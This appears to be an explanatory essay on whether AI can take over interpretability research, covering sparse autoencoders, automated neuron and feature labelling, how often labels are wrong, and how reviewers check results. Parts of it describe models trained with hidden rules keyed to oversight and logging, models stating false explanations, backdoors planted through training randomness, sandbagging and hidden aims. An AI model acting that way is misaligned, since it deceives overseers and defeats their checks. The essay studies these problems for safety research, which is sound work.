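# Automated interpretability as a test of handing alignment research to AI

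## The work being handed over and why interpretability came first

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and how to detect when they don't. Some of it concerns training methods, some consists of tests designed to provoke bad behaviour before a system is released, and much of it is theory about systems more capable than any that exist. Alignment researchers work at AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and at universities and non-profit institutes.

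In 2022 OpenAI's alignment team, then led by Jan Leike, proposed handing much of alignment research to AI. The team would build a system that makes faster and better progress on alignment than people can, and people would check its work. Interpretability, which explains a neural network's behaviour by examining its internal computations, looked like one of the first parts AI could take over. Researchers have been trying to hand it over since 2023, so there are now several years of results for judging the larger proposal.

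### What interpretability researchers do

A neural network is a very large set of numbers that a training procedure adjusts until the network performs well. Developers choose the procedure but not what the network learns from it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats this gap as a safety problem in its own right. Testing a model from outside only partly closes the gap. A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot prove that it lacks one, and a model with hidden aims might behave well during tests.

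Interpretability researchers look inside the network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes the usual procedure as reverse engineering, in which researchers break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test it. If a hypothesis fails, either it was wrong or the researchers divided the network in the wrong places.

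Neurons are the obvious parts to divide a language model into, but they can be hard to interpret. A neuron outputs a single number, its activation, for each token (a word or piece of a word) that the model reads. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a deliberately tiny language model at Anthropic with one layer and 512 neurons. One of these neurons responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages that a browser sends to a website) and Korean text, so no short description covers everything it responds to. One of the team scored a selection of the model's neurons for how well he could interpret them, and the median score was zero, which meant that he could not form even a hypothesis.

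Researchers call neurons like this polysemantic. The leading guess is that this comes from superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a combination of neurons instead of one of its own. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) presents this as a hypothesis, which it still is. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition in those models, and the neurons still mixed unrelated things.

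If concepts are represented by combinations of neurons, the better unit to study is a feature, a direction or pattern in a network's activations that researchers take to stand for one concept. The same tiny model has a feature for Arabic script. Twenty-seven neurons contribute to it with a weight of at least 0.1, but none of them reveals it individually. Even the neuron whose activity matches the feature most closely responds to a mix of non-English languages. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the model's training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active.

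Bricken and colleagues then set the feature to zero, and the model got worse at predicting Arabic text. They also trained a second model from a different random start and found a feature there whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with that of the first feature. This is about as strong as evidence for a feature gets, but "Arabic script" is still a slightly wrong description, because the feature often fails to fire on the prefix "al-", where a different Arabic feature fires instead.

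A circuit is a set of network components that together carry out a task. The standard example is the induction circuit, which consists of two attention heads (components that move information from one position in the text to another). Suppose a text mentions Ada Lovelace on the first page and the word "Ada" appears again on the fifth. The first head records at each word's position which word came before it, so the position of "Lovelace" contains the information that "Ada" preceded it. When the model reaches the later "Ada", the second head finds that position and raises the probability that "Lovelace" comes next. The two heads can therefore continue a pattern that appeared only in the prompt. To confirm a circuit, researchers collect prompts that call for the ability and check whether the circuit accounts for the model's performance on them. Barez and colleagues warn that a circuit that passes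 may still be one of several mechanisms doing the same job.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

Nobody knows in advance which directions to look for. The most common tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a much simpler network that researchers train on the activations of the network they are studying.

It has two layers. The encoder takes an activation vector x, which is the list of numbers that the model under study produces at one place for one token, and computes a strength fᵢ(x) for every feature in a long list. Each strength is a weighted sum of the entries of x plus a constant, with negative results replaced by zero. The decoder stores a direction dᵢ for each feature and rebuilds the vector by adding up the directions in proportion to their strengths, plus a fixed offset b:

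x̂ = b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + … + fₙ(x)·dₙ

Training adjusts the weights, offsets and directions to make the following quantity as small as possible, averaged over a very large number of activations:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · [ f₁(x)·‖d₁‖ + f₂(x)·‖d₂‖ + … + fₙ(x)·‖dₙ‖ ]

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes every active feature, and λ sets the size of the penalty. If λ is too low, the SAE spreads each activation over so many features that none of them means much. If it is too high, too few features are active to reconstruct the vector. The penalty includes the lengths ‖dᵢ‖ because training could otherwise lower it by shrinking all the strengths and lengthening all the directions, without reducing the number of active features.

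This objective does not refer to meaning. Researchers inspected the resulting features and found that they often match concepts people recognise, but researchers still have to inspect each new feature to see whether it does.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) extended the method from the tiny model to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model. The largest SAE had 33,554,432 features. On an average token, fewer than 300 of them were active, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. About 65% of the features were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens, which leaves roughly 11.7 million live ones.

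Each of these features comes out of training as a number in a list. Feature 31,164,353 turned out to respond to the Golden Gate Bridge, but a person or a model had to read the texts that activate it and write that down. A label is a short natural-language description of what a neuron or feature responds to. Writing a good one can be a small research project. In the tiny model, three features responded to base64, a way of encoding data as letters and digits. One responded mainly to the letters and another to the digits. The third seemed to follow no rule until the researchers decoded the strings that activated it and found ordinary text. The label "base64" would have seemed adequate for all three, but it would have missed these differences.

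Bricken and colleagues scored 412 activation ranges from 162 features and neurons by hand and found the work "labor intensive". If a practised person needed ten minutes per feature, scoring the live features of the largest Claude SAE would take close to two million hours, or about a thousand working years. That SAE covers one layer of one model, which Anthropic has since replaced.

### Why this work looked ready to hand over

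Labelling is repetitive, and there is far more of it than people can do. Experiments are also quick. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes how researchers can record every neuron in a network at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and try any input. An AI system can run hundreds of such experiments without a laboratory or a human subject. The results also seemed checkable, because a label implies a prediction about when a feature will be active, and anyone can compare that prediction with the feature's real activity on fresh text. This fit OpenAI's argument that evaluating alignment research is much easier than producing it.

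In the discussion of OpenAI's plan in 2022, one critic granted that evaluating alignment research was probably easier than producing it, but thought it still very hard, since experts could not agree which existing work had been useful. The critic was more hopeful about interpretability. AI assistants might plausibly make big advances there, and those advances looked easier to evaluate than work on corrigibility, which is an AI system's readiness to let people correct it or switch it off. Problems with corrigibility are likely to appear only in systems that already have fairly dangerous capabilities, whereas researchers can already examine the inside of present-day models. The critic also thought interpretability was needed because a model that merely appears aligned would pass ordinary tests, and catching it would take interpretability tools that did not yet exist. OpenAI, the critic argued,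 should therefore say that its AI assistants would help build those tools.

The claim was only that interpretability looked easier to evaluate than a subject in which almost nothing can yet be tested, which is a low bar.

### How much the AI takes over

"Handing over interpretability" to AI can mean anything from having it write captions to having it direct the research. Four arrangements come up often, and they differ in how many decisions people still make.

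| What the AI takes over | Its part | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling components in a one-shot pipeline | Reads texts that activate a neuron or feature and writes a label in a single pass | Which components, which evidence the AI sees, how to test the label |
| Designing experiments, as an interpretability agent | Chooses and runs its own experiments over several steps, then draws a conclusion | Which component or task to explain |
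| Auditing a model, as an auditing agent | Searches a whole model for undesired or hidden behaviour | Which model to search, and what to do about the findings |
| Choosing the question and writing the paper, as an automated alignment researcher | Carries out a research project with little human direction | Whether to believe the paper |

In a one-shot pipeline, a language model (the explainer model) reads some snippets of Arabic that activate the Arabic feature and labels it "text in Arabic script". A model then uses only that label to predict where the feature will be active in other text, and the label's score is how closely the predictions match the feature's actual activity. OpenAI's 2023 study of neuron labelling set this pattern. An interpretability agent could also test the feature on Persian or on Arabic words in Latin letters, notice that it doesn't activate on "al-", and switch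 it off to see what the model then gets wrong.

An auditing agent receives a model, not a component to explain, and has to determine whether anything is wrong with it. Researchers score such agents by whether they find planted behaviours, which are quirks deliberately trained into the model. An automated alignment researcher would have to decide whether features for scripts are worth studying at all.

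Barez and colleagues recommend an arrangement near the top of the table, in which AI extracts features and circuits, ranks and labels them, and runs routine checks. People define the scope, review a sample of the output and draw the conclusions.

### What would count as evidence

It is easy to show that an AI system can produce labels, experiments or papers, but this does little to establish whether the handover works. Four quantities are relevant to that question.

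The error rate is the share of results that are wrong by some standard independent of the AI that produced them. Barez and colleagues want automated pipelines to report an estimated error rate beside every finding, and suggest testing the pipelines on components whose function people have already worked out. An average error rate can mislead, though, because a single model that writes every label can repeat the same mistake across millions of them, whereas human investigators make somewhat independent mistakes.

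Overclaiming, which means stating a conclusion more strongly or more generally than the evidence supports, is harder to count. The Golden Gate Bridge feature shows how it can happen without carelessness. Templeton and colleagues reported that the feature's strongest activations are nearly all on references to the bridge, while weaker ones include other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that most of the time the feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the Golden Gate Bridge, and that naming features after their strongest examples gives a false sense of security. Because people chose that name, a fair test of AI compares its overclaiming with that of human researchers on the same material, which takes more work than counting the AI's mistakes.

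Review load is the human time needed to decide whether to accept an AI-produced result. Barez and colleagues suggest that experts review a random sample of labels, for instance 5%, which would be nearly 590,000 labels for the live features of the largest Claude SAE. A random sample of only 400 is enough to estimate the error rate to within about five percentage points, however many millions of labels there are. But it doesn't show which of the remaining labels are wrong, so anyone who wants to rely on a particular one has to check it.

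Net speedup is the human time a piece of work takes without AI divided by the human time it takes with AI, including time spent briefing the system, reviewing its output and redoing what it got wrong. In a hypothetical example, a circuit analysis takes a researcher 40 hours without AI. With an agent, she spends 2 hours on the brief, 10 on review and 8 on repairs, so the net speedup is 2. If the review takes 30 hours instead of 10, the net speedup is 1 and she saves no time, even if the agent finished its own part in twenty minutes. The ratio is only meaningful if the two analyses are equally trustworthy, because a researcher can inflate the speedup by skipping the review.

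## Are interpretability results easier to check than to produce?

The plan to hand alignment research to AI depends on researchers being able to review its work faster than they could do it themselves, because otherwise they save no time. In OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu wrote that evaluating alignment research is "substantially easier than producing it", especially with AI assistance.

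### The case for easy evaluation

OpenAI had some evidence that assistance helps people evaluate AI output. It had trained a model to write critical comments on its own summaries, and people who read the comments found 50% more flaws on average. The three authors also saw a risk, because a subtle bias in the assistant would affect every evaluation it helped with.

Leike argues in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that in many fields, people can judge work much faster than they can do it. A computer can quickly check the answer to a very large sudoku, though most computer scientists believe no method can always find the answer quickly. Spectators can tell who is winning a football match they could never play in, and shoppers can compare phones they couldn't build.

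His research example is NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. He estimates that writing a paper for it takes over 1,000 hours and that reviewing one takes about 12 (four reviews of three hours each). Even so, when the conference compared different committees' decisions on whether to accept the same papers, the committees agreed 77% of the time.

Agreement between review committees is weaker evidence than it looks. If a conference accepts a quarter of its submissions, two committees that chose at random would still agree on 62.5% of papers on average (0.25² + 0.75²). Agreement also shows only that reviewers share a standard. They rarely rerun the experiments, so they could agree on a paper whose main result is wrong.

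Leike acknowledged exceptions to the principle that checking work is easier than producing it. Signing your name is easier than determining whether a given scribble is your signature. In his AI example, a malicious system writes training code that plants a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a secret trigger switches on) by manipulating only the random numbers used in training. A reviewer who didn't know this was possible would miss it. And if the reviewer can't safely run a piece of code, rewriting it might be easier than finding the flaw.

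His best argument is that human research needs evaluation too. If nobody could recognise good alignment research, a person who solved the problem could not convince anyone else. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that this doesn't settle the matter for AI. People who review a colleague's work usually also have evidence about the colleague, for instance that she is trying to get the right answer and not just to please them. They may not have such evidence about an AI system, and would then need to scrutinise the work itself more closely.

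### What a reviewer can miss

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* that the main bottleneck is the ignorance of whoever commissions the work. He starts from a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The client doesn't understand why this is impossible. A real client like this may accept bad work without noticing, and then won't know what to fix on the next attempt.

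In Wentworth's own example, someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the outcome of an action it has just proposed. A researcher looks inside the model and finds that it is only predicting what text usually follows such a question. Her boss concludes that the model isn't deceiving anyone, so he trusts its answer. The interpretability finding is correct and would pass any test. But a model that is only predicting text has given no information about whether people will be happy, so the boss has no reason to trust its answer.

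*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that expert reviewers also struggle with tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One such task is deciding what a test on a weak model implies about a stronger one. Training an AI on human approval corrects only the mistakes that reviewers notice. AI systems may also make unfamiliar mistakes. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under study that it is being tested, which a human researcher is unlikely to do.

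Other sciences have recovered from shared errors of judgement. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through a medium called the aether, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to abandon the idea. Alignment researchers can't count on this kind of correction, because they might discover their error only after a dangerous system has been released.

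This last objection is weaker for interpretability, where researchers can experiment on a present-day model without releasing anything. How much weaker depends on the kind of check they run.

### Predicting activations

The easiest check is the label score, which measures how well a scoring model's predictions from the label match the network's actual activations. Scoring a label takes more computation than writing it, because the explainer model writes the label in one pass while the scoring model has to make predictions throughout the test text. But scoring takes almost no human time, so researchers can do it for millions of labels.

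A high score shows that the label predicts the feature's activity on the kind of text in the test. Suppose a feature is active only on a random half of the tokens in base64 strings, and the explainer model labels it "base64". In ordinary text, where base64 is rare, the label's predictions would have a correlation of about 0.7 with the feature's activity, even though the feature is inactive on half of the tokens the label picks out. In a test made up entirely of base64, the label would be useless, because it predicts activity everywhere. Choosing text that would expose a bad label requires some idea of how the label might be wrong.

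The score also doesn't show whether the network uses the feature. A feature could track Arabic script perfectly and have no effect on the model's output. The next section covers measurements of how often labels fail even the prediction test.

### Predicting the effect of an intervention

Researchers can instead change the network and check whether its output changes as the explanation implies. Bricken and colleagues did this when they switched off the Arabic feature. Passing this test, unlike predicting correctly, shows that the component causally affects the behaviour, at least on the prompts tested.

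A drop in performance after a component is damaged doesn't show that the component works in the way described. Damage to a network tends to make it worse at something, so a useful test has to predict what will get worse and what won't. Passing such a test still doesn't show that the explanation is complete. A critic in the comments on *Can we safely automate alignment research* said of research in general that they can usually verify an AI reviewer's claim that a paper is missing something, but not a claim that nothing is missing.

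Checking that a circuit leaves nothing out can take a lot of compute. Suppose a small language model has 144 attention heads and a proposed circuit uses five of them. Confirming that those five matter takes five runs per prompt, switching off one head at a time. Confirming that no other head matters takes 139 more, which is still manageable. But if either of two heads is enough to produce the behaviour, it fails only when both are off, so the check must also cover combinations of heads, and there are 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. An exhaustive check would therefore take far more compute than most searches that produce a circuit.

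One quick way to check an AI's circuit is to compare it with one that human experts have published. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) did this for six earlier circuit analyses and found that apparent agreement hid deeper problems. An agent's answers are open-ended and can vary a lot from run to run. There is often no established correct explanation to compare them with, and even the experts' circuit is a hypothesis that has survived some tests.

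### Recovering planted behaviour

Researchers can check an interpretability result against a known answer if they train that answer into the model themselves. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) trained 720 copies of a small language model to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. In one scenario, the model decides whether to violate a safety policy. It sees ten facts about its situation, and its rule uses up to four of them, such as how much oversight there is and whether logging is on. An agent sees ten of the model's decisions and the output of one interpretability tool, then writes down its guess at the rule. Another language model applies the guessed rule to 90 new cases, and the score is the share of cases where its decision matches the trained model's.

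Some of the models also learned to state their real rule, others learned to state a false rule confidently, and others got no training in explanation. When the explanations were truthful, an agent that simply prompted the model to explain itself did at least as well as agents with any interpretability tool. When the explanations were missing or false, tools based on gradients (which measure how much the output would change if an input changed slightly) added 3 to 5 percentage points of accuracy. SAEs and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit.

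Without the comparison with prompting, a test could give an interpretability tool credit for information that anyone could have got by asking. Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on what a tool can add:

gain in best possible accuracy ≤ √( ½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X) )

Here Y is the model's decision on a new input X, D is the set of decisions the agent has already seen, V is the model's own explanation, and W is the tool's output. I is the mutual information, which measures how much someone who already knows D, V and X can learn about Y from W. If the explanation reveals the rule, I is close to zero and no tool can help much.

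Most of the work in this check is preparing the models. Zhong and colleagues trained each model on 100,000 examples and kept only the models that followed their rule at least 95% of the time. After that, scoring is automatic, and other researchers can reuse the models to test any number of methods.

A pass shows that a method can find a rule of this kind in a model like this. Planted rules are much tidier than anything a model is likely to learn from ordinary training, so success doesn't easily carry over to harder settings, but failure in such a simple one is a bad sign. The check also evaluates the method, not any particular finding. If an auditing agent with a good record on planted behaviours reports that a commercial model has a hidden aim, there is no known answer to compare the report with. People have to confirm it some other way, for instance by finding prompts on which the model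 acts on the aim.

### Improving a downstream task

A downstream task is a job outside interpretability that should get easier if someone understands the network, such as predicting what a model will do with an input it hasn't seen. The *Pando* test is an example. To check an interpretability method this way, a researcher has to run the task with and without the method, using the same budget each time. She doesn't have to read the explanation.

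A pass therefore shows that the method supplied useful information, but not that anyone understands the network better. The gradient scores in *Pando* rank the ten facts by their influence on the decision, but they don't describe how the model combines them.

This check suits automation because running it takes so little insight. *Prospects for Alignment Automation*, an online essay, proposes using it as a training signal. One AI system would invent interpretability methods and be rewarded according to how much they help another AI system with tasks the first system never saw. The essay counts a method as interpretability if it uses a model's internals and does better than methods that only observe the model's behaviour.

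A candidate method I first processes the weights and activations of the model M into a stored summary v, without knowing what the tasks will be. Training an SAE on the model would be one way to do this. The method then uses v on inputs x from a task t, and the reward is:

R = E over t∼T [ Rₜ( E over x∼t [ I(x, t, v) ] ) ]

E stands for an average. The inner average is over the inputs of one task, Rₜ is that task's scoring rule, and the outer average is over all tasks in T.

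The essay's pseudocode shows where the comparison with a black-box baseline comes in. An execution agent does each held-out task twice, once without the method and once with it. If p is the agent's performance and c is the amount of computation it uses, then:

reward on task t = Rₜ( p_with − p_without , c_without − c_with )

The agent's computation counts because, with enough of it, the agent could probably do most of these tasks without help. The computation used to produce v doesn't count, so a method can study the network at length once and reuse what it finds. The test tasks are hidden to stop the inventor from building narrow tools. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained to detect one thing in a network's activations, would help with one task but usually not with the others.

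A good task has an answer that takes a lot of computation to predict from behaviour but that researchers can verify reliably. For example, a prompt shows the model ten worked examples before a question, and the method has to predict how much each example contributes to the model's success. Calculating the exact contributions, called Shapley values, requires testing the model with all 1,024 subsets of the examples. Researchers only have to do this once, and can then check any number of methods against the results with almost no extra computation. The essay suggests that about 25 tasks might be enough for the whole scheme.

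The scheme's rules don't allow a language model to be the judge for any task, because optimising against a judge for long enough would produce methods that exploit its biases instead of explaining the network. This is sensible, but it excludes some of the most important safety questions. Searching for inputs that make a model behave badly requires a way to recognise bad behaviour, and for most kinds that means using a person or another model. The essay accepts that the scheme may be unable to optimise for this search directly.

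The hope is that a summary v trained on harmless tasks will also be useful for dangerous ones. The essay's example of where this seems likely is telling sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) apart from ordinary failure. Some of the training tasks involve estimating how well a model could perform at its best, so v should already contain what is needed to tell that a model is holding back.

The essay gives a model that schemes towards a long-term goal as an example of what would stay out of reach. If the goal plays out over a span ten times longer than any input used to develop the method, there is no reason to expect v to represent it efficiently. Researchers also couldn't get the correct answer by brute force, as they can with the ten worked examples.

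The reward might rise without producing much understanding. The essay gives a 25% chance that the scheme would produce a collection of task-specific tools with no systematic insight, and a 15% chance that methods that never look inside the network would do best. A reader also pointed out that the pseudocode trains only the inventor, not the execution agent, so a new kind of method would get no reward unless the agent already knew how to use it.

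Zhong and colleagues tried a small search of this kind, letting an automated research loop look for methods that scored better on their benchmark. After 78 experiments and about 25.5 hours, it had found only modest gains over the gradient tools. This was one benchmark and one small model, so it is weak evidence about larger searches, but it shows that a reliable score doesn't help if there is little for the search to find.

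### What experiments can settle

Carlsmith sorts research by how people can evaluate it. The easiest kind to evaluate comes with a number that should go up or down. Research he calls normal science is harder, and people judge its claims with experiments, formal methods such as mathematical proof, or both. Conceptual research is the hardest, because people can't use either method and can only think and argue. The categories don't depend on how much thought the research took. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but Carlsmith counts it as normal science because others could test its predictions.

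He places work on circuits and audits for hidden objectives in normal science, because it rests on experiments, which are unusually easy to run on AI models. Interpretability as a whole is more spread out:

| Interpretability result | How people can evaluate it |
|---|---|
| An SAE with lower reconstruction error, or a label with a higher score | A number |
| An agent's success rate at finding planted behaviour | A number, because researchers know the answer |
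| A claim that a certain feature or circuit produces a behaviour | Experiment |
| A claim about what a very small network does on every possible input | Formal proof, in principle |
| A claim that features are the right units for explaining a network | Some experiment, but mostly argument so far |
| A claim that a model has no hidden aims | Argument from many partial results |

Automation has an obvious advantage when results can be measured numerically. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) covers ten alignment failures that public benchmarks or automated auditing tools can measure, and warns that the results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

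Experiment and argument are harder to separate than the table suggests. The critic who raised the problem of missing pieces gave an example from neuroscience. Two published measurements of how long nerve cells take to reabsorb a chemical signal are about 1 and 10 milliseconds, and repeating both experiments would only confirm both numbers. The critic's explanation is that one experiment instead measured how fast the chemical clears the gap between the cells. Someone has to suspect this before an experiment can help resolve the disagreement.

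Carlsmith agreed that this takes conceptual thinking, but replied that once someone has proposed the explanation, people can probably test it. That is a good answer if the AI proposes the right explanation, but if it proposes a wrong one that passes the obvious tests, the human reviewer has to think of the alternative, which may be most of the work. For example, the obvious label for the base64 features would have satisfied anyone who hadn't thought to decode the strings.

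A claim that a model has no hidden aims is harder still to check, because people have to assemble it from many results. Bowkis and colleagues warn that the errors in those results may be correlated. Suppose ten checks each have a 10% chance of missing a hidden aim. If they fail independently, all ten will miss it one time in ten billion. But if all ten use labels from the same explainer model, and they fail because that model mislabels the relevant features, they will all fail together about one time in ten. The ten reports would look the same in both cases, and the only direct test of the conclusion is to use the model where it could do harm.

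## Automatic labelling of neurons and features, and how often the labels are wrong

When one explainer model writes all the labels behind a safety argument, the strength of the argument depends heavily on how often those labels are wrong. Researchers have measured this since 2023, and their estimates differ widely, largely because some tested the highest-scoring labels and others tested random samples.

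### How GPT-4 labelled the neurons of GPT-2

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 write a short label for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019. They ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 text excerpts, recorded each neuron's activation at every token, and kept the 20 excerpts that activated each neuron most. GPT-4 wrote its labels from excerpts shown as lists of tokens, with the neuron's activation beside each token.

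To score the label, they gave it to another model, the simulator, along with text that had no activations marked. The simulator predicted the neuron's activation at each token. The score is the correlation between the predictions s and the real activations a, where ā and s̄ are their averages over all the tokens t:

score = Σ (aₜ − ā)(sₜ − s̄) / √( Σ (aₜ − ā)² · Σ (sₜ − s̄)² )

Suppose a neuron's activations on the five words "Closed on Tuesday this week" are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 2. From the label "days of the week", the simulator predicts 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0. The correlation is 0.97, even though the simulator overestimated the peak and missed the weak response to "week". A label that doesn't help the simulator scores about 0.

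Most neurons are rarely active, so a few random excerpts would often give the simulator no activity to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore also scored labels on a mixture of random excerpts and excerpts that strongly activate the neuron. This made the scores easier to measure, but later tests showed that it also made high scores easier to get.

They had a stricter score as well. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes, explain how it works. The researchers replace the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones while GPT-2 is running, and measure how much its predictions of the next token change:

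ablation score = 1 − D(simulated) / D(average)

D(simulated) is how much GPT-2's output changes when the simulated activations replace the real ones, and D(average) is how much it changes when the neuron is set to its average activation everywhere. A score of 1 means that GPT-2 behaves exactly as before. Calculating this score takes much more computation than calculating the correlation, so Bills and colleagues mostly used the correlation, which they found was a reasonable substitute. They also considered whether a model might write labels that another model could decode but a person could not. People preferred the labels with higher scores, which is some evidence against this.

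OpenAI reported that over 1,000 neurons, or about one in 300, had labels scoring at least 0.8, but that the vast majority of labels scored poorly. The average score in layer 10 was 0.147. Scores were lower in later layers and much lower for larger models. GPT-4's labels were also worse than those written by contractors OpenAI hired. OpenAI described most of the neurons with high-scoring labels as "not very interesting" and found many interesting neurons that GPT-4 failed to understand.

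A neuron can score low because GPT-4 wrote a bad label, or because the neuron is polysemantic and no short label would fit. Bills and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by searching layer 10 for combinations of neurons that GPT-4 could label well. The combinations they found scored 0.718 on average. This suggests that the low scores came in large part from labelling neurons singly, but the search optimised the score itself, so the high average is weaker evidence than it looks.

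### An audit of the best labels

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, checked 300 of the highest-scoring labels, picked at random from the roughly 1,700 that scored at least 0.8. They read each label as a claim that the neuron is active on everything that fits the label and on nothing else.

This claim can fail in two ways, so the researchers built two sets of sentences. For the first set, GPT-3.5 listed twenty words or phrases that fit the label and put each into a sentence. For the second set, they searched a large body of text for tokens that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 decided whether each one fit the label. They checked the sentences by hand and found more than 95% were valid.

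The 300 labels had a precision of 0.64, meaning that neurons were active on 64% of the words that fit their labels, and a recall of 0.50, meaning that the labels covered half of the words on which the neurons were active. One neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia. Labels with higher scores weren't more accurate (the correlation was −0.1), but the scores had little room to vary because they were all between 0.8 and 1.

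The test is strict because it counts any activation above zero. OpenAI had claimed only that a label scoring 0.8 accounts for most of what a neuron does when it is strongly active. This might excuse much of the poor recall, but not the poor precision, because a neuron that isn't active at all on "Thursday" doesn't respond to days of the week.

Huang and colleagues also showed how such a label can get a perfect score. Suppose that a neuron is active only on "2000" and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of what the label predicts is wrong. The score comes from ten excerpts, of which five strongly activate the neuron and five are random. If a share n of all excerpts contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts does is:

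1 − (1 − n)⁵ ≈ 5n

If one excerpt in a thousand mentions 2001, this is 0.5%. In almost every test, then, nothing would reveal the mistake.

Their other test checked whether the neurons affect GPT-2's behaviour as the labels suggest. Given "The year after 2023 is", a model should continue with 2024. The researchers ran the same prompt with 2000 in place of 2023, recorded a neuron's activation, and inserted it into the run with 2023. If the neuron carries the year, GPT-2 should now answer 2001.

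Huang and colleagues tested whether changing neurons changed a model's answers as expected, on tasks involving numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations. They chose neurons that scored well on a relevant label. On most tasks these neurons had about as much effect as neurons picked at random. On numbers they had more effect, but still far less than neurons found by directly measuring which were active on the relevant words. Changing a single neuron did not change the answer as expected on any task. These results are partly due to neurons often being poor units of explanation, and labels of SAE features might do better.

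### Detection and fuzzing

By 2024 researchers were mostly labelling SAE features, which far outnumber neurons. Simulation was too slow for that many features because the simulator has to make a prediction for every token. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released a cheaper open-source system in July 2024, and *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen et al., 2024) developed it further. Writing the labels for a million features cost about $200 with an open-weight model, which left scoring as the larger problem.

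Paulo and colleagues treat a label as a way of sorting text into passages where the feature is active and those where it isn't. In detection, a scoring model uses the label to predict which 32-token passages in a set activate the feature. A typical test has 100 passages with the feature active and 100 random ones without it. The active passages include equal numbers from each tenth of the activation range, so weak activations count as much as strong ones.

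In fuzzing, the scoring model is given passages with certain tokens marked and has to identify which passages are marked correctly. Some passages have marks on the tokens where the feature is active, and others have marks on random tokens. A label that describes the right kind of passage but the wrong word can pass detection and fail fuzzing. A label that names the right word but leaves out necessary context can do well at fuzzing and worse at detection, especially if the word is common.

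Paulo and colleagues compared these scores with human ratings of 81 labels over 700 passages. The rank correlation was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection, which is reasonable agreement for a score that takes little compute. But the raters judged how well a label described the active tokens in a passage, and an overly broad label can do well at that too. For example, if a feature responds to "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", the label "the word 'stop'" still accurately describes every passage in which the feature is active.

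The labels had also improved relative to people's. EleutherAI found that language models' labels were similar to a person's, although the person was one of the researchers and labelled only 35 features. The choice of examples affected the labels in both systems. When the explainer model was given only the passages that activated a feature most, it wrote precise labels that failed on weaker activations. Passages from the whole range of activations led to labels that covered more of the feature's activity but were sometimes too broad to mean much. The name of the Golden Gate Bridge feature, which people chose, also fails on weaker activations.

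A low score may also come from errors by the scoring model. EleutherAI found that in fuzzing its scoring model failed to recognise passages with random marks, which should be the easy part of the task. It also asked a model to write ten sentences that fit a label, then tested whether they activated the feature. For a significant share of 300 labels, they didn't. Either the model wrote poor sentences or the labels left out something essential, and this test can't distinguish the two.

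### Rare features and broad labels

The main weakness of detection is that passages that activate the feature are far more common in the test than in ordinary text. Paulo and colleagues note that a typical SAE feature is active in less than 0.01% of contexts, but half of their test passages activate it.

 

*Semantic Regexes* (2025) follows the version of detection on Neuronpedia, a public website that stores features and their labels, and uses 50 passages of each kind.

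In an invented example, a text has 10 million tokens. A feature is active on 1,000 of them, its label fits 5,000, and 600 are in both groups. Each token counts as one test item to keep the arithmetic simple.

| | Feature active | Feature inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label fits | 600 | 4,400 | 5,000 |
| Label doesn't fit | 400 | 9,994,600 | 9,995,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | 10,000,000 |

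The label fits 600 of the 1,000 active tokens, or 60%. It correctly excludes 9,994,600 of the 9,999,000 inactive ones, or 99.96%. Balanced accuracy, a common way to report detection, is the average of these two rates, about 80%. But the feature is active on only 600 of the 5,000 tokens that fit the label, so someone who uses the label to predict that the feature is active will be right 12% of the time.

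The two figures differ because of how rare the feature is. If π is the share of test items on which the feature is active, r is the share of active items that the label picks out, and f is the share of inactive items that it wrongly picks out, then:

precision = π·r / ( π·r + (1 − π)·f )

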